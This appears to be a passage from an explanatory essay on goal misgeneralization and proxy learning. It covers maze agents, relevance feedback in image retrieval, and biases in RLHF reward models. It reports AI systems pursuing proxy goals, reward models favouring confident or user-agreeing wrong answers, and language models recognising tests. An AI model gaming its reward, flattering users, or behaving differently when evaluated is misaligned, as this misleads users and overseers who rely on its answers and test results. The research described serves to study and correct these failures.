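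Shah and colleagues also produced a similar failure in a language model without any reinforcement learning. They gave Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model, ten examples of a dialogue in which the computer asks for the values of unknown letters and then evaluates an expression. Each expression had exactly two unknowns. Gopher handled expressions with one or three unknowns, but when asked to evaluate 6 + 2, it replied "What's 6?" The examples fitted both the intended rule, to ask for whatever is unknown, and another rule, to ask at least one question before answering. A test with three unknowns differed from the examples but still fitted both rules, so distinguishing them required an expression with no unknowns.

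### When training cannot separate two goals

As explained earlier, Friedl and colleagues call training ambiguous if exactly the same policies are best for two objectives under all the conditions it covers. One of Shah and colleagues' examples is simple enough to check by hand. An assistant learns to book flights from the past choices of a user called Alice. It scores each flight by a weighted sum of its cost, its number of stops and whether it flies at night. Alice's own weights are −1, −5 and −3, so she dislikes all three. The assistant has learned the weights 1, −5 and 2. In one of the two training choices, Alice picked the first of these flights:

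| Cost | Stops | Night | Alice's score | Assistant's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0 | Yes | −10 | 9 |
| 4 | 1 | Yes | −12 | 1 |
| 8 | 1 | No | −13 | 3 |

In each of the two training choices, both sets of weights put the same flight first, because only one flight was non-stop and both sets penalise stops heavily. Now suppose the assistant has to choose between two non-stop flights, a day flight that costs 3 and a night flight that costs 8. Alice's scores are −3 and −11, but the assistant's are 3 and 10, so it books the expensive night flight. Early retrieval programs combined colour and texture with the same kind of weighted sum, so a system does not need a neural network to learn a wrong goal.

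*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) defines a level as non-distinguishing if every policy that is best for the proxy is also best for the true goal, even if the reverse does not hold. For example, suppose a mouse should find cheese in a maze, but walls completely enclose the cheese. Every policy then earns zero under the true goal, so all of them are equally good by that goal, including those that pursue the proxy goal of reaching a corner. The two goals have different sets of best policies, but training in this maze will never discourage the mouse from going to the corner.

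Ambiguity leaves open which goal the agent will learn. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, analyse a simple model in which a system follows one of several fixed policies at random. Training adjusts a number ηᵢ for each policy, and the probability wᵢ of choosing a policy is proportional to e^(ηᵢ). If rᵢ is the average reward of policy i and r̄ is the average over the whole mixture, training changes ηᵢ at the rate

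wᵢ(rᵢ − r̄).

Suppose the system goes to the corner 30% of the time, goes to the cheese 20% of the time, and otherwise wanders and earns nothing. In training the cheese is always in the corner, so the corner and cheese policies both earn 1, and the average reward r̄ is 0.5. Their probabilities therefore grow at rates of 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 and 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10. Training widens the corner policy's initial lead even though both policies earn the same reward. This is only part of the explanation, because training a real network also changes the policies themselves.

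### True return and proxy return

An agent's return is the total reward it collects in an episode, usually with later rewards counting for slightly less. To tell a wrong goal from a lost capability, a tester can calculate two returns on the distinguishing levels. The true return uses the intended reward, and the proxy return uses a reward for whatever the tester suspects the agent is pursuing. The tester uses the proxy reward only for measurement, not for training.

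| | High proxy return | Low proxy return |
|---|---|---|
| High true return | The agent achieved both, so the levels may not force a choice | Intended goal |
| Low true return | Wrong goal | Lost capability, or a goal the tester did not measure |

Abdel Sadek and colleagues used this comparison in three maze games modelled on those of Langosco and colleagues. In the first, the goal is for a mouse to reach cheese, which is usually in the top left corner, and the proxy is to reach that corner. In the second, the cheese is usually on a dish, and the proxy is to reach the dish. The episode ends when the mouse reaches either, so it can't reach both. In the third, the mouse collects keys to open chests, and only opening chests earns reward. There are usually more chests than keys, and the proxy is to collect more keys than it needs.

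Agents that earned a low true return on the distinguishing levels generally earned a high proxy return there, and they also did well on the ordinary levels. Together, these results suggest that the agents had learned the wrong goal. The third game was harder to score because opening chests requires some keys, so the researchers recorded the average number of keys the mouse was carrying. The distinguishing levels had only three chests, which means an agent carrying more than three keys had probably collected some it didn't need.

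The bottom right cell of the table is the least certain. If a tester had scored the CoinRun agent on staying beside the wall, the agent would have had low returns on both that goal and the coin once the wall was permeable. The tester might have concluded that the agent had lost its skills, even though it was running to the right as competently as ever.

A high proxy return is also not quite enough to show that an agent learned the wrong goal. Running to the end of a level shows that the agent can jump over obstacles, but not that it can recognise a coin in an unfamiliar place. Under Shah and colleagues' definition, a tester would also have to check whether the agent learns to collect the coin after a little retraining.

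Langosco and colleagues' comparison between pursuing a reward and following a fixed rule, described earlier, does not depend on a single suspected proxy. They tested it on a 20-by-20 grid, treating every accessible square as a possible goal. For paths that led reliably to the goal's old position, the method gave a probability of over 99.9% that they came from something pursuing a goal. For paths that imitated an agent lost outside its memorised route, the probability was 7%. The researchers generated these paths by rule instead of training agents to produce them, and they note that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

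### How many distinguishing levels training needs

Complete ambiguity is an extreme case, since most training data will include a few cases that separate the goals. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a few may not be enough to rule out a policy that pursues the proxy. Let α be the share of training levels that distinguish the goals, and let all returns lie between 0 and 1. Because training is never perfect, assume it may stop at any policy whose average return is within ε of the best. A policy that always pursues the proxy loses nothing on the ordinary levels and at most 1 on each distinguishing level, so its average loss is at most α. If α ≤ ε, training may therefore stop at this policy.

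For example, the policy that pursues the proxy is acceptable with α = 0.02 and ε = 0.03. If 95% of levels after deployment are distinguishing and the policy loses more than 0.8 on each, its average loss is more than 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76. The earlier calculation, in which a rule using only the proxy scored 95%, works the same way, except that here the average is a misleading guide for training as well as testing.

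To find out how large the share of distinguishing levels has to be in practice, the researchers trained agents with shares from 0.001% to 10%, as well as 0% and 100%. They used standard training, which draws levels at random from a fixed mixture. In the corner game and the key game, agents kept pursuing the proxy until about 10% of the levels were distinguishing. In the dish game, 1% was enough to stop them, even though the researchers had tried to make agents more likely to pursue the dish by including six copies of its position in their input and only one of the cheese's.

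Langosco and colleagues greatly reduced the failure in CoinRun by placing the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels. In a maze experiment, they kept the cheese near one corner but gradually widened the area where it could appear. This was less effective, because the agent kept using location as a proxy until the area was quite large. So no single percentage seems safe for every task, and varying a cue slightly may help less than the designer expects.

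### Letting an adversary choose the levels

If distinguishing levels are rare, a training method could search for them and use them more often. Abdel Sadek and colleagues do this with regret, which is the difference between the best possible return on a level θ and the return the agent's policy π gets:

regret(π, θ) = max V(π′, θ) − V(π, θ).

Here V is the return, and the maximum is over all policies π′. A second program, the adversary, searches for levels where the agent's regret is high, and the agent trains on them. A mouse that always runs to the corner has high regret when the cheese is reachable but elsewhere, so the adversary will supply more such mazes until the mouse learns to go to the cheese. The method is called minimax regret because it aims to make the largest regret as small as possible.

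An adversary that looked for low returns would not work as well. It would choose mazes with the cheese walled in, where every agent gets zero and has nothing to learn. An adversary that looked for high regret would avoid these mazes, because the best possible return is zero and so regret is zero too. When the researchers trained agents on the levels with the lowest returns, the agents did not become competent on any levels.

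Minimax regret provably rules out goal misgeneralization in the ideal case. If an agent can see the whole level and its regret is at most ε on the worst one, its return is within ε of the best possible on any mixture of levels. The guarantee covers only levels that the adversary could have chosen, and real adversaries search imperfectly.

The simpler of the two adversaries in the experiments stored levels with high regret and replayed them. The other, ACCEL, also made small changes to stored levels. In the corner game, both prevented the failure when 1% of levels were distinguishing, while standard training still failed at that share. ACCEL did best when it could calculate each level's highest possible return exactly. In that form, it was robust in all three games at every share above zero that the researchers tried.

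Such a calculation is possible in a small maze but rarely elsewhere, so the researchers also tested an estimate, the highest return the agent had achieved on the level. With this estimate, ACCEL did worse than standard training in the key game. On levels with few chests, agents rarely opened many of them by chance, so the estimate of the best return was probably too low. Regret could then appear low on a level where the agent wasted its time collecting keys.

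In the main experiments, ACCEL's changes never moved the cheese away from the corner or the dish, so they could not turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one. When the researchers allowed such changes, ACCEL found and used distinguishing levels even if the original training set contained none. The designer doesn't have to name the proxy, only to include the cheese's position among the things that can change, but someone who had never thought of moving the cheese might not do that. The method also needs a correct reward on the unusual levels. A game can supply one automatically, but a person judging an unusual situation may get it wrong.

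A good average can also hide remaining failures. The researchers tested one agent from each type of training on 122 versions of the same maze that differed only in where the cheese was. More agents found the cheese in more places as the methods improved, but some still failed to collect it when it was in certain positions.

### Agents that follow more than one goal

The table of returns works best when an agent pursues either the intended goal or the proxy. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) found more graded preferences. The researchers trained 108 agents to reach objects, such as a red cross or a black ring, in mazes. Twelve agents learned one goal, and the other 96 learned two in sequence. Each test maze contained two objects, and the researchers recorded which one the agent reached first. They tested 276 pairs of objects, 100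 times each, including some with a colour or shape that no agent had seen in training.

They then tried to summarise each agent's choices by giving every object a score s. The probability of choosing object A over object B was

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s_A − s_B))).

If A's score is 1 higher than B's, for instance, the agent should choose A about 73% of the time. In about 90% of the held-out pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often. The agents therefore had fairly consistent preferences in situations they had not been trained on, although for many pairs they did not choose the same object every time.

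Shape usually influenced the choices more than colour did, whereas Langosco and colleagues' agent had preferred the yellow gem to the red line. The mazes, objects and training all differed, so the two results don't establish a general preference for shape or colour. They suggest that a tester should measure the preference in each system instead of assuming it.

The agents' first goals also still affected their behaviour after they had learned the second. If the two goals shared a feature, such as colour, the agents valued that feature more and learned less about the new one. Reversing the order of the goals could produce an agent with quite different preferences. A tester who knows only the last stage of training may therefore look for the wrong proxy. Brown and Young built a simple model of how preferences develop during training. It predicted the agents' choices well from their training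 history, even for types of history not used to fit it.

Reward can also select among behaviours that a system already has. Barzdukas and colleagues taught a small language model two ways of answering multiple-choice questions. As "Alice", it answered questions labelled A and refused those labelled B, and as "Bob" it did the opposite. They then rewarded correct answers to questions labelled A. Accuracy on these rose from 40% to 63%, while accuracy on questions labelled B fell from 40% to zero, because the model now almost always answered as Alice. The questions were identical apart from the label, so the model still had the ability to answer those labelled B. Because the researchers had deliberately trained both behaviours into the model, the experiment does not show how often ordinary training produces such a mixture.

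A language model may also bring associations to a task from its earlier training. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the model GPT-OSS-20B moved one step at a time through a grid towards a goal square. In some grids it needed a key to open a door, and it always succeeded. The researchers then removed the door, which made the key useless. The model still reached the goal in 98.9% of runs, but it picked up the key in 17% of them, and 75% of its inefficient moves were towards the key.

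In another grid, two equally short paths led to the goal, and one of them had a useless key on it. The model took the key in 67.3% of runs, compared with about 50% expected if it had no preference between the paths. It reached the goal in 71.4% of runs with the key and 75.5% without it, but with about 100 runs of each kind, this difference could easily be due to chance. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. The result shows that an object can influence an agent without earning any reward or preventing it from reaching the goal, but it is not a clear case of goal misgeneralization because nobody had trained the model in these grids. Recording only success would have missed the effect in the first grid almost completely.

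The same experiments show how a lack of capability can look like a wrong goal. The researchers used the model's internal activity to roughly reconstruct its map of its own position, the goal and the walls. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed one, so many errors may have come from a poor map rather than a different goal. This evidence is suggestive at best, because the reconstruction was itself often inaccurate. Some agreement would also occur by chance, since two of the four possible moves in an open grid may lead towards the goal.

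### Comparing an agent test with a split query

Moving the coin follows the same logic as dividing a photograph of a horse on grass. The retrieval score was a sum over small blocks, so the tester could calculate exactly how much the horse and the grass each contributed, but an agent's path can't be divided this way. Moving the coin may also change which obstacles lie between it and the agent, so the researchers needed many levels and a baseline with an invisible coin.

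Shah and colleagues also apply the idea to image classifiers. They describe a network that recognised wolves by the snow around them as competently pursuing the goal of detecting snow. This fits their definition, but skill and goal are hard to tell apart in a classifier because it gives only its answer. An agent that runs past the coin shows its skill separately, by getting over the obstacles.

An agent's actions also affect the situations it meets later, whereas a search program's results leave the picture collection unchanged. In another of Shah and colleagues' games, the agent collects apples, avoids monsters, and can pick up shields that destroy any monster that runs into the agent. They trained one agent on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were nearly always present and shields were worth having. In 200-step episodes, this agent often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting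 shields at the expense of apples. Agents trained on 100-step episodes did not have this problem. A 25-step test would not have revealed it, because shields become useless only after the agent has destroyed the monsters.

Colour histograms also mix cues, but anyone can see how much each colour contributed to a score. Brown and Young, by contrast, had to run thousands of episodes to estimate each agent's preferences.

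A histogram also gives the same result for the same pixels whether or not someone is testing the program, but an agent that recognises a test could go to the coin during the test and pursue something else in ordinary use. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) found internal signals that helped to distinguish test prompts from ordinary conversations in all six language models they studied, although the models rarely mentioned being tested. They also cite a case where an outside evaluator declined to assess an advanced model's alignment because the model so often said it was being tested.

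## Correcting the proxy with human feedback

After researchers find a proxy, they still have to correct the system that uses it. Retrieval researchers mainly did this with relevance feedback, in which the user marks some results as relevant or irrelevant and the system adjusts its next ranking. Developers of language models do something similar when they train a reward model, which learns to score answers from people's comparisons of them. Both methods let people correct a system by judging examples, without having to name the proxy. However, their judgements may fit the proxy as well as they fit the intended feature.

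### Marking results and searching again

*Relevance Feedback*, by Rui, Huang and colleagues, describes a loop for users who know nothing about the system's features. At first, every measurement has the same weight. The system ranks the collection and shows the top results, and the user marks each one on a five-step scale from highly relevant to highly non-relevant. The system then changes the weights and ranks the collection again, and the user can repeat the process.

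To choose the new weights, the system makes a separate ranking for each measurement, such as a colour histogram or a texture measure. It adds up the user's marks for the pictures at the top of that ranking, so a measurement that would have found the right pictures on its own gains weight. A measurement usually consists of several numbers, and the system weights each number k by

wₖ = 1/σₖ,

where σₖ is the number's standard deviation among the pictures that the user marked as relevant. If these pictures all have nearly the same value, that value is probably part of what the user wants.

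An older method, which J. J. Rocchio developed for text search in the 1960s, moves the query itself. It shifts the query's vector q towards the average of the relevant examples and away from the average of the irrelevant ones:

q′ = αq + β × (average of relevant) − γ × (average of irrelevant).

Lecture notes from the University of Cambridge give 1, 0.75 and 0.15 as reasonable values of α, β and γ for text.

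For an example with two features, take the imaginary horse pictures from earlier and describe each by its shares of green and brown. The query, a horse on grass, is (0.70, 0.20), the empty meadow is (0.85, 0.05) and the horse on a beach is (0.05, 0.45). The program multiplies a picture's green value by the query's, does the same for brown, and adds the two results to get a score. The user marks the beach picture as relevant and the meadow as irrelevant. Suppose the program counts the original query among the relevant pictures, and gives their average a weight of 0.65 and the irrelevant picture a weight of 0.35. The new query is

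0.65 × (0.375, 0.325) − 0.35 × (0.85, 0.05) = (−0.05, 0.19).

| Query | Horse on grass | Empty meadow | Horse on a beach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.53 | 0.61 | 0.13 |
| After the relevant example only | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| After both examples | 0.00 | −0.04 | 0.08 |

With only the relevant example, the meadow still ranks first, because the average of the two horse pictures remains more green than brown. Adding the irrelevant example puts the horse on the beach first. But the original photograph, which also shows a horse, then scores almost zero, because the program now penalises green instead of rewarding it.

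Reweighting uses the same judgements to give more weight to features that vary less among the pictures marked relevant. Between the two horse pictures, green varies by 0.65 and brown by 0.25, so brown gets 72% of the weight. If the user had instead marked a second horse on grass, at (0.72, 0.35), green would have varied by 0.02 and brown by 0.15, and green would have got 88%. That judgement would also have been correct, but it would have strengthened green, the proxy.

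### Why irrelevant examples helped more in later rounds

Müller, Müller and colleagues, in *Strategies for positive and negative relevance feedback in image retrieval*, compared positive and negative examples on 2,500 pictures from a Swiss television company. Three users had judged which pictures were relevant to each of 14 queries. The researchers used these judgements to simulate feedback on the first 20 results, so every method received the same feedback.

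Adding irrelevant examples to the relevant ones helped modestly in the first round of feedback and much more in later rounds. Relevant examples alone improved the precision-recall curve by about 20% in the first round but only 2 to 3% in the second. With both kinds, the gain was about 25% in the first round and another 10% in the second, and results kept improving through the fourth.

This is probably because the top results already resemble the query. Both the relevant and the wrong pictures among them share many features with it, so giving those features more weight keeps the wrong pictures near the top. An irrelevant picture shows the system which features to avoid, which lets the query move to a different part of the collection. In the table above, only the meadow provided this information.

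Irrelevant examples can also harm a query. When Müller and colleagues treated every unmarked picture in the results as irrelevant and gave it full weight, some results were worse than with relevant examples alone. An irrelevant picture may share useful features with the relevant ones, as a picture of a meadow does with one of a horse on grass. Averaging the relevant and irrelevant examples separately, as Rocchio had proposed, largely avoided the problem and improved results by up to 9%.

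In text search, by contrast, positive feedback is much more valuable than negative, according to the University of Cambridge notes, and most systems give irrelevant examples less weight or none. A relevant document may contribute words the user had not thought of, while a relevant picture from the top 20 contributes mostly colours and textures the query already had. With only 14 image queries, though, it is hard to know how general the difference is. Some of the measured improvement also came from relevant pictures already in the results moving up the ranking, rather than from new ones.

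### What feedback cannot add

Feedback, like setting weights by hand, changes only how much each existing feature counts. Rui and colleagues therefore had to assume that low-level features can capture high-level concepts. Huiskes and Lew give the example of trying to find pictures of Amsterdam by colour alone. A user could mark hundreds of canal pictures as relevant and still get pictures of Venice, because colour histograms don't distinguish the two cities.

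The main test by Rui and colleagues could not reveal this limit because they defined a simulated user's true need as a set of weights on the system's own measurements. They treated the pictures found with those weights as relevant and counted how many the feedback loop could recover. The loop recovered many of them, mostly in the first round. This shows that it can find the right weights when they exist, but there may be no weights that describe a search for horses.

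People from fields such as art and library science also compared the interactive system with one that had fixed weights, and all of them rated the interactive one much higher. In one example, a search with a photograph of a glacier first returned some pictures of buildings. After feedback, it returned many more pictures of ice and water, although the system was still comparing only colour and texture.

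Most later studies also simulated the user, according to Huiskes and Lew. The simulated user was perfectly consistent and usually judged pictures by the theme labels of the Corel discs. Suppose it is searching for the "night" theme and marks a night scene from the "Paris" disc as irrelevant. The loop will then give less weight to darkness and more to whatever else the pictures on the "night" disc share, such as a tint. Because the same labels supply both the feedback and the final score, the score will rise with each round as the program gets better at recognising the disc rather than night scenes. Huiskes and Lew don't report such a case, but it follows from the way the methods work.

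Real users are also less predictable than simulated ones. They often mark a picture as relevant when it has only one of the properties they want, especially early in a search when nothing better is available. Huiskes and Lew cite evidence that the pictures different people consider relevant to the same topic often differ by more than 40%. They recommend collecting several people's judgements and testing whether the system can adapt to each person.

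They also propose two ways to separate poor learning from poor features. The first divides a method's precision by the best precision any classifier can reach with the same features and plenty of examples. If the best is 0.40 and feedback reaches 0.30, its efficiency is 0.75, and most of the remaining errors are due to the features. The second adds the answer as a feature, equal to 1 for relevant pictures and 0 for others. Rocchio's method can fail even with this feature, because if 100 other features each differ by 0.2 between two pictures, they add 100 × 0.2² = 4 to the squared distance, while the answer adds at most 1. The right feature is therefore not enough if the method cannot reduce the influence of the others.

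### Learning a score from comparisons

To train a reward model, developers usually show people two answers to the same prompt and ask which is better. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard design. A language model turns the prompt and an answer into a vector, and a final layer turns the vector into a score. The difference between two answers' scores determines the probability that people prefer one to the other, by the same formula that described the maze agents' choices between objects. Training adjusts the model to make the choices people actually made more probable. Developers then train a second language model to write answers that score highly, a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

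Comparisons leave the score partly undetermined. For instance, adding five points to the score of every answer to a prompt does not change any probability. That ambiguity is harmless, but there is a larger one. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Bias Substitution* that many reward functions can explain the same preferences, and that more data of the same kind does not remove the problem. If the better answer in every pair is also the longer one, a score based on length fits all the comparisons, just as green fits two pictures of horses on grass.

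*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) gives an example with two answers to the question of why leaves change colour in autumn. One correctly explains that chlorophyll fades. The other is longer, uses bold text and exclamation marks, and includes an invented "autumn hormone". The reward model FsfairX scored the false answer slightly higher.

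One example could be a fluke, so they also split a standard test by whether people had preferred the longer or the shorter answer. FsfairX agreed with the human preference 95% of the time when people preferred the longer answer and 78% of the time when they preferred the shorter one. The gap suggests a bias towards length, but the questions where people preferred the shorter answer may also be harder. A better test changes the answer's length while keeping the question and the answer's correctness the same.

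### Changing one cue at a time

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, ran several such paired tests on five reward models, four of them at or near the state of the art and one older. For length, they had a language model solve school mathematics problems many times, and chose one correct and one incorrect solution to each problem. They then had it rewrite the correct solution at greater length. A reward model that judges only correctness should choose the right solution over the wrong one equally often in both versions. The researchers tested other cues in a similar way:

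| Cue | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Correct solution expanded from about 171 words to 477 | The older model rewarded length, and several newer ones penalised it |
| Confidence | Expression of doubt added before an answer | All five models usually scored wrong answers higher without the doubt |
| Position | Correct option moved within a list | Significant effects in all five, with deviations of 2 to 28% |
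| Agreement | User's message suggests a wrong answer | The models sided with the user in 24 to 63% of cases |

Most surprisingly, some of the newer models score a short wrong solution above a long correct one. Their developers had chosen training data to remove the old preference for long answers, and apparently overcorrected. The test can't completely isolate length, because a solution that a language model has padded may also be less clear. But padding doesn't simply make every solution look worse, since the older model showed the opposite result.

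The confidence test only added phrases such as "I'm not entirely sure". When the correct answer included such a phrase, the models' accuracy fell by 22.6% on average. Training a language model on these scores would reward it for sounding certain whether or not it was right.

To test agreement with users, Fein and colleagues used only questions that the reward model answered correctly when the user made no suggestion, so a lack of knowledge can't explain why it agreed with a mistaken user. Agreeing is right when the user is correct, but the model that agreed with correct suggestions most often, at 99.6%, also agreed with wrong ones 58% of the time.

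Scores also depended slightly on whether an answer resembled the writing of a particular language model. The correlation averaged about 0.1 but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some pairs of reward model and language model.

### Removing a direction from the reward model

If a reward model's internal vector has a direction that corresponds to a cue, researchers can remove it. Fein and colleagues averaged the vectors of answers with an expression of doubt, subtracted the average for the same answers without it, and scaled the result to length 1. If p is this direction and h is the vector of a new answer, the corrected vector is

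h′ = h − α(p · h)p.

With α = 1, this is the same operation that removed "black and white" from CLIP's query vector in the search for expensive televisions. The final layer then calculates the score from h′. Developers can do this without retraining the reward model, but they need to know which cue to remove.

The correction worked well for length and doubt. In the older model, the correlation between length and score on a broader test fell from 0.61 to 0.07. In one of the newer models, which had penalised long answers, it rose from 0.27 to 0.31. After the correction for doubt, the models scored direct answers higher when they could answer the question and hedged answers higher when they could not. This is close to the intended behaviour, and a fixed penalty for confidence could not have produced it.

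Average accuracy on a general test of reward models fell by at most 0.8 points, from 70.1% to 69.3%. This loss was well below the five-point limit that Fein and colleagues tested against, which is generous because it is about the spread between the top five models on that test. When they used the corrected models to choose the best of 64 solutions to each mathematics problem, average accuracy rose slightly, from 62.1% to 62.8%.

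The best strength for removing the confidence directions varied between models. The researchers measured calibration by scoring low, medium and high confidence labels for each answer and correlating the highest-scoring label with correctness. Fully removing the directions raised this correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 in one model but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 in another, where the directions had partly carried real information about whether the answer was right.

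The method did not work at all on agreement with the user. Whenever the researchers reduced agreement with wrong suggestions, they also reduced agreement with correct ones or caused some other loss. The direction that represents agreeing with the user seems to overlap with the one that represents being right.

Shinoda and colleagues tried to suppress five formatting cues by fixing the activity of fewer than 2% of a model's neurons at typical values. This reversed the ranking of the two answers about leaves. But on the pairs in which people had preferred the shorter answer, FsfairX's accuracy rose by only 0.1 points. Subtracting a length penalty from each answer's score raised it by seven points, but lowered accuracy by about two points on the pairs in which people had preferred the longer answer. The neuron method avoided that drop mainly because it changed little on this test, though language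 models trained on the corrected labels usually did somewhat better than those trained on the original labels.

Both methods require a list of cues. Yang and colleagues try to avoid this by training the reward model to divide its vector into one part that predicts people's preferences and another that holds everything else. They report better accuracy and less sensitivity to length and agreement. But if length predicts the preferences in the training data, nothing in those data forces it into the second part. Lamparth and colleagues similarly argue that identifying causes would require assumptions that preference data alone cannot justify.

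### When one bias replaces another

Even if a correction removes a bias from the reward model, the language model trained on its scores may change in other ways. Lamparth and colleagues, who include three of the researchers behind the paired tests, demonstrated this with a simple length penalty. They trained a small language model on scores from one of the strongest reward models, after subtracting

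λ × (number of tokens) / 100.

The researchers used λ = 0, 4 and 8, with four training runs for each. As λ rose from 0 to 8, the average answer shrank from 204 tokens (words or parts of words) to 170, as intended. But the model's expressed confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 0.56 to 0.41. Its confidence also became a poorer guide to whether it was right. The model's accuracy on a multiple-choice test did not change, and the researchers detected no change in its tendency to give in to users.

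With no penalty, confidence and trivia accuracy stayed at their original levels, so the penalty caused the changes. Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution, because training pressure shifts from one cue to another. Hedging lengthens a response, and reward models tend to score it lower even without the penalty. At λ = 8, a nine-token expression of doubt lowers the score by 0.72 points, so the language model can increase its reward by leaving it out. The experiment does not show that greater confidence caused the loss of accuracy, since shorter answers may also have left out useful reasoning.

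The mathematics shows how a cue can grow although its own reward stays the same. Suppose that the reward model's score is

a × length + b × confidence + w × quality,

and that each property varies around zero with a standard deviation of 1 in the original language model's answers. Let ρ be the correlation between length and confidence. Training usually includes a penalty, with strength β, for moving away from the original model. Under simple assumptions, removing the reward for length then changes average confidence by

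−ρa/β.

If longer answers tend to be less confident, with ρ = −0.5, and both a and β are 1, removing the reward for length raises confidence by 0.5, because that reward had been lowering confidence. Similarly, if length has a correlation of 0.3 with quality, removing its reward lowers average quality by 0.3.

Lamparth and colleagues classify the possible outcomes by what happens to the true reward, meaning how good the answers really are, and to cues other than the one the developers targeted:

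| True reward | Other cues stay the same | Another cue changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Success with a side effect |
| Stays the same | No real effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

They prove that no score on a fixed set of answers can reliably distinguish success from substitution or overcorrection, even if the tester knows the true reward of every answer in the set. The proof keeps the reward model, the correction and the test set the same, and changes only the language model that training starts from. Every test score stays the same, but the outcome can be success, success with a side effect, substitution or overcorrection. A tester can tell these outcomes apart by examining the answers the language model gives after training, with and without the correction, and measuring the other cues as well as the quality.

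A fixed test can be misleading, as one published correction for length bias shows. The correction estimates how scores depend on length across all prompts, then subtracts the estimate. When Lamparth and colleagues applied it to five reward models, the average correlation between length and score fell from 0.32 to 0.04. But a language model's answers are compared with other answers to the same prompt. Within prompts, the four strongest reward models ended up penalising length, and in three of them the penalty was larger than the original bias.

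They also surveyed 30 published works on correcting such biases, and none reported enough evidence to rule out substitution. Twelve measured an improvement in the trained language model's answers but did not report the effect on a stated list of other cues. The methods may still have worked. Even the recommended test covers only the cues on the tester's list, so the influence of an unlisted cue could still grow.

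### A ranking and a training target

Relevance feedback and reward modelling both infer what people want from a limited number of judgements, which several features may explain equally well. The most useful judgement is one that distinguishes between these features, such as marking an empty meadow as irrelevant or preferring a hedged correct answer to a confident wrong one. Both methods can also overcorrect. The query in the earlier example began to penalise green, and the newer reward models penalise length.

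Early image retrieval programs used only features that their designers had listed, so a user's feedback could at worst give those features the wrong weights. A reward model learns its own features, so it may be able to represent properties that a colour histogram cannot, such as correctness. It may also learn cues that nobody thought to measure, such as resemblance to one language model's style.

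A bad ranking also leaves the picture collection unchanged, whereas a language model trained on a reward model's scores produces new answers to suit those scores. In theory, the best policy under the usual training objective gives each answer y the probability

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) × e^(r(y)/β),

where π₀ is its probability before training, r is its score and β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the original model. Suppose that 10% of the original answers sound very confident, and that these score one point higher than the rest. With β = 0.5, their share rises to 45%. With β = 0.2, it rises to 94%. A small bias in the score can therefore dominate the answers if training optimises hard enough.

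Generating several answers and keeping the one with the highest score is closer to a retrieval ranking, since it only selects from what the language model already produces. But the developer can generate as many answers as they like. If 10% of answers sound very confident and these always score higher than the rest, the selected answer will sound very confident 41% of the time with five candidates and 99.9% of the time with 64.

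Testing a reward model on ordinary answers may give only weak evidence of how well it scores the answers that training or selection eventually favours. In retrieval, a tester could at least inspect the whole collection in advance, but a reward model has to score answers that did not exist when people made their comparisons.

### Flawed judgements or wrong generalization

A reward model may favour confident answers because of how people compared the answers or because of what the model learned from their comparisons. If people chose whichever answer sounded more certain without checking it, the model learned what they rewarded, and the problem is misspecification. If they checked every answer carefully, but the correct answers in their sample also happened to sound more certain, then their judgements were sound and the model generalised from them wrongly.

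In the first case, more judgements of the same kind would strengthen the bias, so the developers would need to give the judges better instructions or more time for checking, or use different judges. In the second, they could add comparisons in which the hesitant answer is the correct one. To find out which case applies, a tester could give the altered pairs to the people who made the original comparisons. If they also choose the confident wrong answer, their judgements are at least part of the problem.

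Fein and colleagues argue that much of the earlier work attributes biases in reward models to wrong generalization from simple correlations and gives too little attention to misspecification. Their tests show that biases exist but cannot separate the two causes, because the tests compare the reward models with known correct answers rather than with the judgements in the training data. The ease of removing a bias doesn't identify its cause either, because a reward model could represent a real human preference along a single direction and a mistaken generalization in a much more complicated way.

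The diagnosis also depends on which system the tester is examining. A reward model may give confident answers higher scores because it generalised wrongly from sound judgements. But for the language model trained on those scores, the preference for confidence is part of the objective. If the language model becomes overconfident because confidence earns a higher score, it has learned the objective it was trained on, so its failure is one of misspecification.
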